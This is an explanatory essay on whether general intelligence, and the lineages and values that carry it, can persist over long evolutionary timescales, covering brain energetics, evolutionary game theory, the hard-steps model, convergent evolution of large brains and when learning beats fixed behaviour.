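# Is general intelligence stable over very long periods of evolution and competition?

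## What would it mean for intelligence to be stable?

General intelligence is the capacity to solve many kinds of new problem, rather than a fixed skill for one kind. Many animals seem to have some of it. The astronomer Ćirković notes in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) that only one species on Earth has had enough of it to search for civilisations beyond Earth. It is an open question whether such a trait lasts once it exists.

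Intelligence might not be stable, because the human brain uses so much energy that it has to keep providing enough benefit to make up for it. *From fossils to mind* puts the adult human brain at about 2% of body mass and 20% of daily energy intake; a child's brain, while it is forming connections fastest, takes more than 60% of the body's resting metabolism. The brains of mice and monkeys make up a similar share of their bodies, but according to *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism* they use only 8% and 13% of the energy.

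Human intelligence has been very successful so far. In the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in total, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that people and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has more than halved. In *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025) multiplied the mass of each kind of animal by the distance it travels in a year. The total for humans was about 40 times that for all wild birds, land mammals and land arthropods combined. But two centuries of success are very little evidence about whether intelligence will still be successful over the next two million years.

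### Three things that can last or fail

Something is stable if it persists for some length of time despite some disturbance. With intelligence, three different things might persist, and it is easy to ask about one and argue about another. The first is the lineage, meaning the line of descent and whatever successors it leaves. The second is the lineage's intelligence, which it may gain or lose over time. The third is the lineage's values, meaning what its members care about for its own sake and act to bring about.

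A lineage can end without its intelligence or loyalties failing first, for example if an asteroid kills a clever species. Neanderthals may be a real case. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* places their brains among the largest in the genus *Homo* relative to body size, yet they went extinct.

A lineage can survive while losing its intelligence. If people were stranded on an island where food is scarce and nothing new ever happens, their descendants thousands of generations later might still feed their young and defend their kin, but have brains half the size and be unable to work out anything their parents had not shown them. The extinct *Homo floresiensis* had less than half the brain mass of modern humans, though this does not show that its ancestors had larger brains. The adaptationist scenario, which *Fermi's Paradox* traces to the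 palaeontologist David Raup and the novelist Karl Schroeder, extends the idea to technological species, which evolve back into well-adapted forms without high intelligence.

Finally, values can be lost while the other two remain. Suppose that some settlements in a valley spend a tenth of their income on music and festivals, and others spend everything on buying land. If the second kind always buys out the first, the valley ends up full of capable people living a life that its founders would have hated. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Value erosion is the loss of what agents care about through such competition.

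### General intelligence and the size of brains

The contrast between general capacity and fixed skill is easiest to see in animals. A bird that stores food may have an excellent memory for places but no special talent for anything else. Even behaviour that looks thoughtful can be fixed. A digging wasp measures its burrow before putting a larva and its prey inside, but if it is interrupted, it starts the whole sequence again. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, treat a collection of such skills as the probable starting point for vertebrates. They find the evolution of anything more general puzzling, because open-ended learning produces useful behaviour less reliably than a fixed skill does and may need a disproportionate amount of tissue that uses a lot of energy. They expect it to evolve where conditions are unpredictable, which suggests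 that it might be lost if conditions became predictable.

Psychologists also use "general intelligence" in a narrower sense. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, *g*, typically accounts for around 40% of the variation in scores. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that *g* is a statistical abstraction and can't support inferences about how a cognitive trait evolved. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes the related point that *g* describes a sample of a population and does not measure how general any one agent's ability is. Every member of a population could lose half its ability without changing the correlations between tests, so for intelligence to be stable, the capacity itself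 has to last.

Researchers can't test the intelligence of extinct animals, so they rely on brain size instead. Relative brain size compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. A common version, the encephalization quotient, divides actual brain mass by expected brain mass. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives humans a quotient of 7 to 8 and the African elephant 1.3, although the elephant's brain is three to four times heavier than ours.

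The quotient then depends on how "expected" brain mass is calculated. For a century biologists plotted the logarithm of brain mass against the logarithm of body mass and drew a straight line. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, fitted data from 4,679 species and found that the relationship is curved, with brain mass rising less steeply with body mass among larger animals. The straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kg for a sperm whale, and the curve about 7 kg. The actual brain weighs about 7.8 kg, so the whale has a quotient of 0.65 and counts as small-brained by the straight line, but has a quotient of 1.1 and counts as slightly large-brained by the curve.

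Even with the right curve, relative brain size does not settle what an animal can do. It does not match cognitive ability in capuchins and gorillas, for example. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* reviews work by several researchers who think absolute brain size is the better guide among primates. *Why big brains?* raises the concern that relative size can also shift because the body has changed. If a species grows larger while its brain stays the same size, it will appear to be losing intelligence. Counting neurons does not solve the problem. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) consider the link between neuron counts and performance too noisy for inferring behaviour from fossils. They also point to small-brained fish with some abilities comparable to those of large-brained animals,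 including primates. A fall in relative brain size is therefore a reason to suspect a loss of intelligence, but it does not establish one.

### Stability under selection

Selection is change in a population that happens because some heritable types leave more copies than others. It involves no foresight. The standard notion of stability under selection is the evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone follows it. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the idea into wide use in 1973, in a paper on why animals rarely fight to the death.

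The exact condition has two parts. Write E(A, B) for the payoff, in offspring, of playing A against B. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, counts a strategy I as evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I); or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

A rare mutant almost always meets the common type, so how well it does against that type normally determines whether it spreads. If it does as well against the common type as the common type does against itself, the rare encounters with other mutants determine the outcome. The common type is then stable only if it does better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

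The textbook example is the Hawk-Dove game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out. Two animals want a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury costs C. A Dove retreats from a Hawk and shares with another Dove. Take V = 4 and C = 10. The payoffs to the player on the left are then:

| | against Hawk | against Dove |
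|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

A Hawk among Doves scores more than the Doves do (4 against 2), and a Dove among Hawks scores more than the Hawks do (0 against −3), so neither pure strategy is stable. If a fraction p of opponents play Hawk, then playing Hawk earns 4 − 7p on average and playing Dove earns 2 − 2p. The two are equal at p = 0.4, which is V/C. Every strategy earns 1.2 against opponents who play Hawk 40% of the time, so the first part of the condition gives only a tie. The second part breaks the tie, because the 40% strategy scores more against a mutant that plays Hawk with probability q than the mutant scores against itself. The difference is 5(0.4 − q)², which is positive for every q other than 0.4.

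Members of the stable population average 1.2, while members of a population of pure Doves would average 2, so a stable outcome isn't necessarily a good one. The result also depends on the payoffs. If V is greater than C, Hawk takes over completely. Some games, such as rock-scissors-paper, have no stable strategy. Others have several, and the starting mix determines where the population ends up. High intelligence could conceivably be stable where it is already common but unable to spread where it is rare.

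### Stability among agents who look ahead

Agents who can see where a process is heading may stop it. A state is strategically stable if agents who foresee the consequences have no reason, or no power, to leave it.

Another of Maynard Smith's models shows how much the two notions can differ. Two animals display at each other, and the one that gives up first loses. The longer the contest lasts, the lower both animals' payoffs. The evolutionarily stable strategy is to pick a waiting time at random from an exponential distribution, but the average payoff is then zero, because the losses from waiting cancel out the value of the prize. Maynard Smith remarks that rational beings in the same position would agree to toss a coin. Each would then get half the prize on average and lose nothing by waiting.

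The problem with the coin toss is that whoever loses would now rather fight. Foresight gives the two sides a reason to make the agreement, but something else, such as a reputation or a police force, has to give them a reason to keep it. Selection can produce a similar arrangement without foresight. If both animals can tell which of them arrived first, the rule "the later one retreats" can be evolutionarily stable even though arriving first gives no advantage in a fight. And foresight may change nothing if the parties have no means to coordinate. Assadi's example is the rise of agriculture, which on this account spread through competitive pressure without anyone choosing it.

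So each kind of stability can exist without the other. A population at its evolutionary equilibrium may leave it once its members learn to negotiate. An alert government may, while it stays in power, preserve a state of affairs that selection would otherwise erode within a few centuries.

### Differential growth

How fast selection works follows from a short piece of algebra. Let two types grow at constant rates g1 and g2, so that their numbers are N1(t) = N1(0) exp(g1 t) and N2(t) = N2(0) exp(g2 t). Divide one by the other:

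N1(t)/N2(t) = [N1(0)/N2(0)] × exp((g1 − g2)t).

Only the gap between the growth rates matters. With a gap of 1% a year, the ratio of the faster-growing type to the rest increases by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, in 1,000 years. A type that begins as one individual in 10,000 then makes up 69% of the population. A gap a thousand times smaller, too small for anyone to notice, produces the same change in a million years.

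This is the basis of most arguments that intelligence or values cannot last, but it works only while its assumptions hold. One assumption is that growth can continue. Anything that grew at 1% a year for 10,000 years would multiply about 3 × 10^43 times, which is more than any planet could hold. If the two types compete for the same space, the faster-growing one can still displace the slower one after the total stops rising. If each fills its own territory and can hold it, both growth rates fall to zero and the ratio of one type to the other stops changing.

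Members of a type and their descendants must also remain that type. Suppose the slower type shrinks by 1% a year relative to the faster type, but each year one in 10,000 of the faster type turns into the slower type, by mutation or by a change of mind. The slower type then settles at about 1% of the population (0.0001 divided by 0.01) and never disappears.

The gap between two types' growth rates can also depend on how common each type is, which is called frequency dependence. In the Hawk-Dove game, Hawks gain on Doves when they make up less than 40% of the population and lose ground when they make up more, so neither type drives out the other. The rule also assumes that nobody intervenes. Agents who dislike the trend can tax, ban or isolate the faster-growing type if they notice in time and have the power.

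### The Fermi question, observers and timescales

Astronomers have so far found no sign of technological civilisations beyond Earth. The Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is why, given the age and size of the Galaxy. Ćirković gives estimates of one million to 100 million years for the time needed to settle the whole Galaxy. He puts the Earth's age at 4.46 billion years and the median Earth-like planet in the Galaxy at about 1.9 billion years older, so a typical head start would be at least 19 times the settlement time. The lack of any sign is equally consistent with intelligence arising rarely, arising often but not lasting, or lasting without spreading or showing itself. If the explanation is that civilisations fail, nearly all of them must fail, because a single survivor with a long head start could have settled the whole Galaxy.

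The evidence from Earth is also subject to an observer selection effect, because observers can find themselves only where observers have evolved. Whether one habitable planet in ten produces a technological species or one in a billion, every such species will find that its ancestors survived and became more intelligent. Our own past is therefore weak evidence about how often that happens. Other lineages are better evidence, since crows or elephants could have died out or lost their large brains and people would still be here to study their remains.

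The answer may also depend on the span of time. Institutions and customs change over thousands of years; farming, according to *Circling the drain*, began some 11,000 years ago. Bodies and brains change substantially over millions of years. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) traces a sustained rise in relative brain size among primates across more than 55 million years. The history of planets and the Fermi question involve billions of years. A civilisation that lasted ten million years would have existed for some 900 times as long as farming has, but for only about 1/450 of the Earth's history.

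## How rare are large brains, and what does their rarity show?

If high intelligence is rare on Earth because it is seldom useful, that would also be a reason to doubt that it lasts. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan argued about the rarity of intelligence in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996). Their question was whether searching for signals from other civilisations was worthwhile, but much of the argument concerns evolution on Earth.

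Mayr argues mostly by counting the lineages that did not evolve intelligence. For about 2 billion years life consisted only of simple cells without a nucleus, and none of their many lineages led to intelligence. No fungus or plant has become intelligent either. Of the 60 to 80 major groups of early animals, only the one that includes vertebrates produced what Mayr calls genuine intelligence, and within it only one of about 24 orders of mammals produced high intelligence. Mayr guesses that as many as 50 billion species have existed, only one of which founded a civilisation. Intelligence has evolved far less often than eyes, which evolved scores of times.

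The total number of species is very uncertain. *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) gives an estimate of about 100 million, which is 500 times lower. The count also treats every species as a separate attempt at evolving a large brain. But a bacterium could not realistically evolve one, and two species of beetle share almost all of their anatomy, so the number of separate attempts must be far smaller than the number of species.

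Mayr could think of only two reasons for the rarity. Perhaps selection does not favour high intelligence, since millions of species get along without it. Or perhaps it is extraordinarily difficult to acquire, because brains need so much energy and because human ancestors needed an unusual combination of circumstances. Intelligence would be rare in both cases, but the consequences for stability are very different. If selection does not favour intelligence, a lineage that acquires it by luck will probably lose it again, whereas if it is merely difficult to acquire, it may be very useful to any lineage that has it.

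Sagan agreed that nothing very like a human is likely to evolve twice, but thought this didn't matter, because a creature that can build a radio telescope might live in the sea and look nothing like us. There may be many routes to such a creature, so at least one could be likely to succeed even if each is unlikely to. With 1,000 independent routes, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success on a given planet, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Nobody knows how many routes there are, so this argument shows only that Mayr's conclusion does not follow from the improbability of the human route.

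In a later exchange quoted by Lineweaver, Sagan added that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than stupid, and that the fossil record shows an overall trend towards intelligence. Mayr replied that bacteria, fungi and plants had not become smart. Sagan answered that some bacteria did become smart, because bacteria are our ancestors. But Lineweaver points out that the other bacteria have kept evolving for about 3 billion years without becoming intelligent.

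### Is there a trend towards larger brains?

The best-known evidence for a trend towards larger relative brain size is a graph by Harry Jerison, which shows it rising over the past 200 million years, with humans at the top. Lineweaver objects that anyone who picks the most extreme feature of a living species and traces it back through that species' ancestors will find a rise. Lineweaver's mock graph of relative nose length, for example, climbs steadily towards the elephant, but it doesn't show that evolution tends to produce longer noses. Jerison's graph also gives some single species their own line while other lines stand for thousands of species, which makes the few rising lineages look more typical than they are.

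A fairer test would include as many lineages as possible and not start from humans. Venditti and colleagues did this with 1,504 mammal species. Like Baker and colleagues, they found a curved relationship between brain and body mass, and the curve fitted the data better than a separate straight line for each order.

They then estimated how fast relative brain size had changed along each branch of the mammal family tree. For each species, they added up the change along the whole path from the root of the tree. If the species with the most total change also have the largest relative brains, most of the change must have been upwards. This was true across all mammals, but only because of primates, carnivores and rodents. The trend was strongest in primates and absent in the remaining mammals.

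Among primates, brain mass increased on more than 80% of branches and body mass on fewer than 65%, so their large relative brains are not mainly a result of shrinking bodies. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed at a median of 23 times the background rate for mammals. That is extreme, but the rate was about 21 times background on the branch leading to a small mouse, *Mus musculoides*, and about 16 times on the branch leading to living elephants. These rates measure the amount of change, not whether relative brain size increased or decreased.

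Mammals therefore do not show the general trend that Sagan described. But the rise in primates appears across the order, for which Venditti and colleagues had data on 227 species, so it is not just a result of looking back along the human lineage.

### Does evolution keep arriving at intelligence?

Even without a general trend, separate lineages might repeatedly evolve intelligence. The independent evolution of similar features is called convergence. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has collected many cases, some of which Lineweaver lists. Sabre teeth evolved in both marsupial and placental mammals, and flight evolved in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. If only a few designs work well, lineages will tend to evolve them repeatedly, and a large, flexible brain may be one of those designs.

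Lineweaver replies that these lineages were not really independent. Animals that evolved eyes separately had first shared some 3,500 million years of ancestry, during which the chemistry of light detection evolved, and had then been apart for only about 500 million years. Dolphins and humans had a common ancestor about 85 million years ago, which already had a head, a small brain and a set of genes that could alter its size. Life on another planet would share none of this ancestry, so Lineweaver thinks the large brains of dolphins are no evidence of what to expect there.

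This is a good objection to conclusions about other planets, but on Earth the shared machinery makes it easier for intelligence to evolve again. If crows, dolphins and monkeys have all inherited the means of enlarging a brain, another highly intelligent species is more likely to evolve than Mayr's count suggests.

Lineweaver also argues that a large brain is not enough to produce technology, since dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years and have not built a telescope. This doesn't show that dolphins lack general intelligence, because an animal that lives underwater and has no hands could have it without being able to build anything.

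Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, looks at what had to be in place before technology was possible. Human technology depends on cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps what the last one made and improves on it. Mussini's list of preconditions is high general intelligence, social life, tool use and socially transmitted behaviour. By this count the combination has evolved at least eight times, all within roughly the last 100 million years:

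| Group | Timing of the main changes |
|---|---|
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | Probably in the late age of dinosaurs and after it |
| Parrots | Probably 30 to 40 million years ago |
| Crows and their relatives | Within about the last 15 million years |
| Elephants | Sustained growth in relative brain size from about 30 million years ago |
| Whales and dolphins | Jumps in relative brain size about 35 million and 15 to 20 million years ago |
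| Apes | Within the last 18 million years |
| Old World monkeys | Within the last 18 million years, separately from apes |
| New World monkeys | Within the last 27 million years |

The cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) are the most informative case, because their last common ancestor with vertebrates probably had no brain, so shared brain anatomy can't explain why both groups became intelligent. Newer evidence of convergence comes from primates. *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage* (Raia and Melchionna, 2026) describes a comparison of 51 species, which found that a part of the cerebellum linked to the prefrontal cortex expanded separately in some New World monkeys and in the Old World monkeys and apes. This region's relative size accounts for about half of the variation in general intelligence between species.

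Open-ended cumulative culture has evolved only once, in humans. New Caledonian crows may come closest among birds, since they appear to have changed an older tool design step by step.

### Intelligence can become common without being favoured

Mussini offers an explanation of how the eight origins could have occurred without selection favouring intelligence. If each lineage's intelligence rises or falls at random but cannot fall below zero, the lineages spread out over time, and the most intelligent one tends to move further from zero. If the number of lineages is also growing, there are more chances for one to reach an extreme.

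Mussini thinks that the number of species has grown roughly exponentially since animals became common, and that this is why so many intelligent groups appeared so late. Other researchers regard the apparent exponential growth as a result of uneven fossil sampling. Mussini also reproduces a curve from 1983 for the highest encephalization quotient (EQ) at each time, with t in millions of years before the present:

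ln EQ = 0.0135 × (531 − t) − 6.23.

On this curve the maximum doubles about every 51 million years. But three of the most recent data points are species of *Homo*, so Lineweaver's objection about elephants' noses applies here too.

If the random model is right, an intelligent lineage is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain more. Some lineage would nearly always be highly intelligent, but it need not be the same one for long.

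This matters for Mussini's conclusion that the "permanence" of technological intelligence should increase as a biosphere ages. Permanence here means the fraction of time during which at least one technological species exists. Mussini assumes that the average lifetime of these species stays constant. If they arise at random at a rate r and last for an average time L, at least one exists for a fraction 1 − exp(−rL) of the time. If each lasts a million years and one arises every 100 million years, the fraction is 1%. If one arises every million years, the fraction is 63%, although each species still lasts a million years.

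### The hard-steps model

We can also judge how difficult intelligence is to evolve by when it appeared. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed this in 1983, and *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out his argument before criticising it. Humans appeared when the Earth was 5 billion years old, to the nearest billion, and the Sun's main lifetime is about 10 billion years. Carter saw no reason why the pace of evolution should be related to the lifetime of a star. So the typical time needed to evolve intelligent observers could be much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, about equal to it, or much longer.

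Carter compared the time observers typically take to evolve with the lifetime of a star. If evolving observers typically took much less time, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If the two times were about equal, that would be an odd coincidence. Carter therefore concluded that observers typically take much longer to evolve than a star lasts. On most planets, then, the star dies before any observers evolve, and observers exist only on the few planets where evolution happened to be quick enough.

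Carter explained the long wait by "hard steps", which are necessary evolutionary events that each take, on average, a long time compared with the time available. If a step happens at a small constant rate λ, the chance that it has happened by time t is about λt. If n such steps must happen in order, the chance that all of them have happened is about

P(t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ/n!

so P is proportional to tⁿ. With five hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is about 32 times as likely to produce observers.

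Now consider only the planets that succeed within their habitable time T. The fraction of them that have succeeded by time t is P(t)/P(T), which is (t/T)ⁿ, and the average date of success is T × n/(n + 1). Carter took T to be 10 billion years. Later models of the Earth's climate suggest that the biosphere, or at least its land plants, will die out 1.0 to 1.9 billion years from now, so 5.6 billion years is a better value. The two assumptions give quite different results:

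| Number of hard steps | Success within 5 of 10 billion years | Success within 4.6 of 5.6 billion years | Average date of success if T is 5.6 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 82% | 2.8 billion years |
| 2 | 25% | 67% | 3.7 billion years |
| 5 | 3% | 37% | 4.7 billion years |

Carter allowed only one or two hard steps, because with more, humans should have appeared nearer the end of the Sun's life. With the shorter habitable time, five steps fit well. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The model predicts roughly even gaps of about 0.9 billion years between them, and the actual gaps average 0.84 billion years.

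We can't tell from the good fit how improbable the steps were, because the rates cancel out of P(t)/P(T). If each of five steps takes ten times the habitable time on average, about one planet in 12 million completes them all in time, and if each takes 100 times, about one in 1.2 trillion does. The dates of completion have almost the same distribution in both cases.

In 2021, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a step model to argue that the timing of these transitions suggests intelligent life is rare. According to Mussini, their estimates make success very likely if the biosphere lasts as long as a red dwarf star could allow. We would expect this if the chance of success grows as a steep power of the time available, t.

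Mussini accepts that the earlier transitions may have been hard but doubts that the last one, from social, tool-using animals to technology, was. Such animals have existed for at most 100 million years, out of a possible 1,300 million before the Earth becomes uninhabitable for them. If the transition were a single hard step, then on a planet where it happens, it would be equally likely to happen at any point in that span, so the chance of it happening in the first 100 million years would be only about 8%. That is moderate evidence that the step was not hard, but not strong evidence, because an 8% chance is not very small.

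### Did humans have to wait for oxygen?

Mills and colleagues reject an earlier part of Carter's argument. Carter dismissed the idea that intelligence normally evolves quickly, because he found it hard to think of anything that could have delayed it so much on Earth. Geologists can name several possible causes, the most important of which is a lack of oxygen.

The atmosphere contained almost no oxygen for up to 52% of the Earth's history. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of that history had passed. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53 to 59% of the present level. An open fire needs about 88%, so no species could have developed a technology based on burning fuel for most of the Earth's history. Mills and colleagues suggest that each of the supposed hard steps was possible only once environmental conditions like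 these allowed it, and may then have been quite likely.

They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. The rise of oxygen might itself have been luck, in which case there would still be hard steps, but in geology instead of biology. They think oxygen was probably bound to accumulate once photosynthesis had evolved, and they propose testing this by checking whether many older Earth-like planets have oxygen-rich atmospheres, as they should if this is right. It is also uncertain whether low oxygen held back the first animals.

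A lack of oxygen cannot explain the last 400 million years of the delay, because there was enough oxygen by then. Mussini attributes this part of the delay to the time evolution needed to produce enough variety. The two accounts are compatible, and neither requires human intelligence to be a fluke.

The hard-steps model also relies on each step having happened only once. Mills and colleagues, drawing on the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, give two reasons why an event might look unique even if it was not especially unlikely. The first is that other cases may have died out without leaving recognisable traces. About 100 million years ago, for example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures, long after the ancestors of plants had done so. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella*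 had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that organisms had acquired photosynthetic structures in this way twice.

The second reason is that the first lineage to succeed may prevent others from following, by taking the resources they need or changing the environment. Mills and colleagues raise the possibility that human-like intelligence evolved several times among our close relatives and that our species drove the others to extinction, though researchers debate whether this happened to the Neanderthals. In Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist*, Mills finds it comforting that another technological species might follow if humans died out. But that species would be a new origin of high intelligence, so its appearance would not show that ours had been stable.

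### From rarity to instability

The rarity of human-like intelligence shows that it is unstable only if it has evolved many times and kept disappearing. If it is rare because it is difficult to evolve, we can learn almost nothing from its rarity about how long it lasts. If it is rare because the first species to have it eliminates its rivals, then intelligent lineages die out but intelligence itself survives.

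In the simple model used above, the average number of technological species alive at any time is rL, the rate at which they arise multiplied by how long they last. An average of one could mean that such a species arises every 100 million years and lasts for 100 million, or that one arises every million years and lasts for a million. The number alive today doesn't show which history occurred, but the second would leave about 100 extinct technological species in 100 million years.

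Mussini looked for signs of earlier species that might have been evolving toward technology and found none outside the lineages of today's intelligent animals. The largest-brained dinosaurs apart from birds, the troodontids, had relative brain sizes similar to those of ostriches and chickens. *Kawingasaurus*, a burrowing relative of mammals from about 255 million years ago, had three times the encephalization quotient of similar animals living at the time, but its quotient of 0.52 is well below the average for living mammals. These findings are evidence against a long history of intelligence being gained and lost. They do not rule out brief episodes, because the fossil record is fairly complete for whole families of animals but misses most individual species.

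The human record is too short to be much evidence about long-term stability. Mayr dates the modern human cortex to about 300,000 years ago. Even if a species like ours lost its intelligence or died out after a million years on average, with a constant risk, it would have a 74% chance of lasting 300,000 years. The observer selection effect makes our survival even weaker evidence.

Mussini's eight groups provide more evidence, but all of them have living members. A group that became intelligent 60 million years ago and vanished ten million years later could easily be missing from the list. The family tree that Venditti and colleagues used may also omit lineages that died out long ago.

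Evidence that high intelligence is unstable has to come from lineages that once had it. The case would be convincing if palaeontologists found 20 lineages that had separately evolved relative brain sizes like those of apes, and 15 of them had died out or gone back to small brains within five million years, while most of their small-brained relatives in the same places had survived. The comparison with relatives is necessary because nearly all species die out eventually, whatever their brains are like. Mayr's billions of unintelligent species don't provide such evidence, because lineages that never evolved high intelligence can't show whether it lasts.

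## When does natural selection favour a costly brain?

Selection maintains a large brain only while its benefits to reproduction outweigh its drawbacks. Both depend on how the animal lives, so a lineage that evolved high intelligence under one set of conditions may lose it under another.

### What a large brain costs

The human brain uses a fifth of the body's resting energy, but some much smaller brains use a larger share. Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, measured brain metabolism in 11 ant species. The brain accounted for 6% of resting energy use in the species with the largest workers and 38% in the species with the smallest. Small ants have large brains for their size, and those brains also use more energy per gram. So a high energy share doesn't indicate high intelligence.

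An animal with a larger brain has to get the extra energy from somewhere. In 1995, Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that human ancestors saved it by evolving smaller guts, since guts also use a lot of energy. A richer diet needs less digestion, so the gut could shrink as the brain grew. Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik's broader expensive-brain hypothesis holds that a lineage can either take in more energy or use less on anything else, including growth and reproduction. In 2011, Ana Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler compared 100 mammal species and found no trade-off between brains and guts, but larger-brained species did carry less fat. Perl and colleagues mention the idea that fat and brains are alternative ways to protect against starvation.

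Large brains also take a long time to mature. González-Lagos, Sol and Reader write in *Large-brained mammals live longer* that, as a result, more of the young die before they grow up and the survivors start breeding later.

A large brain may also mean fewer young at a time. *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation using phylogenetic multiple imputations* (Todorov, Blomberg and colleagues, 2021) compared 176 species of marsupials. Marsupial young are all born at an early stage and grow their brains almost entirely after birth, so differences in reproduction are less likely to distort the comparison than in other mammals. Litter size was the only reproductive, social or ecological trait tested that had a clear effect, and species with larger litters tended to have smaller brains. The result is not very secure, because the estimated probability that larger litters go with smaller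 brains was 96%, and a simpler analysis of the 117 species with complete data did not confirm the effect.

The amount of energy a brain uses can also change. In the ants, species that had branched off more recently used less energy per gram of brain. This may be because their workers had become larger, but the finding shows that selection can reduce a brain's energy use without eliminating the brain.

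### What might make up for the costs

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, a large brain helps an animal deal with new or unusual problems, such as a failed food supply or an unfamiliar predator. The animal therefore lives longer, and the extra years of breeding make up for starting to breed late.

Suppose an animal has a 70% chance of surviving each year and produces one offspring a year from the age of two. It will have an average of 1.6 offspring over its lifetime. If a larger brain delays breeding until the age of four, that average falls to 0.8. To bring it back to 1.6, the larger brain must raise the chance of surviving each year to about 78%.

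González-Lagos and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 493 mammal species and found that those with relatively larger brains live longer and have longer reproductive lives. The relationship held after they allowed for body size, metabolism, diet, habitat and how much scientists had studied each species. They also cite evidence that large-brained birds and mammals are more likely to succeed when people introduce them to new places.

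The correlation between brain size and lifespan doesn't show which causes which. A large brain may help animals live longer, but animals that live long for some other reason, such as having few predators, may also find a large brain more useful because they have more time to benefit from what they learn. Both effects could occur together. A longer lifespan also doesn't necessarily lower the risk of extinction, since long-lived species that breed slowly may recover poorly from a disaster.

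The marsupial study found no relationship between brain size and group living, diet, home range or play. This counts against simple explanations in which one of these factors drives brain size, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that a large brain acts as a general buffer. The researchers also had to estimate many missing values, including those for play in 68% of the species.

### When does learning beat fixed behaviour?

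The benefit of a flexible brain depends on how predictable the world is. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises David Stephens's 1991 argument that learning is useful for events that change between generations but are regular within one. An animal can inherit the right behaviour if nothing changes between generations, and what it learns is soon useless if everything changes from one day to the next.

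Imagine an animal that chooses between two kinds of fruit n times in its life. One kind is good and the other is worthless, and each good choice brings a benefit b. An animal with fixed behaviour always picks the kind its ancestors picked, which is right with probability p. A learner guesses for its first k choices, gets half of them right, and is right every time afterwards. It also pays a cost c per choice for its larger brain. The average payoffs per choice are:

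- fixed behaviour: bp
- learning: b(1 − k/(2n)) − c

Learning therefore wins if

1 − k/(2n) − c/b > p.

If n = 20, k = 4 and c/b = 0.15, the learner gets 18 of its 20 choices right on average. Its brain uses up the benefit of three right choices, leaving it with the benefit of 15. Fixed behaviour does equally well if it is right 15 times out of 20, so natural selection favours learning only when p, the chance that the inherited choice is right, is below 0.75.

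Now suppose the world becomes more predictable and p rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The learner, which is right 90% of the time, is still right more often than the fixed type, but selection now favours the fixed type because its brain needs fewer resources. If numbers of offspring are proportional to payoffs, the ratio of learners to fixed types falls by about 6% per generation. If the two types started in equal numbers, fewer than two learners would remain for every 1,000 fixed types after 100 generations.

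The threshold also depends on the learner's lifespan, speed and costs:

| Change to the example | Value of p above which learning loses |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.75 |
| Brain costs a third as much (c/b = 0.05) | 0.85 |
| Long life (n = 100) | 0.83 |
| Short life (n = 8) | 0.60 |
| Slow learning (k = 10) | 0.60 |

So far we have assumed that the learner's knowledge stays correct for life. Suppose instead that the learner makes each choice after the first four correctly with probability q. Its average payoff per choice, as a fraction of b, is then 0.1 + 0.8q − 0.15. If q is below about 0.69, the learner does worse than an animal that has no larger brain to maintain and guesses every time with a 50% chance of being right.

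The calculation also assumes that average payoffs decide the outcome. If a bad generation affects every animal with the fixed behaviour at once, the average overstates how well they do. Suppose they leave 1.2 offspring each in four generations out of five and 0.4 in the fifth. The average is 1.04, but over the five generations their numbers fall by 17%. Learners that leave one offspring each in every generation would replace them despite having a lower average.

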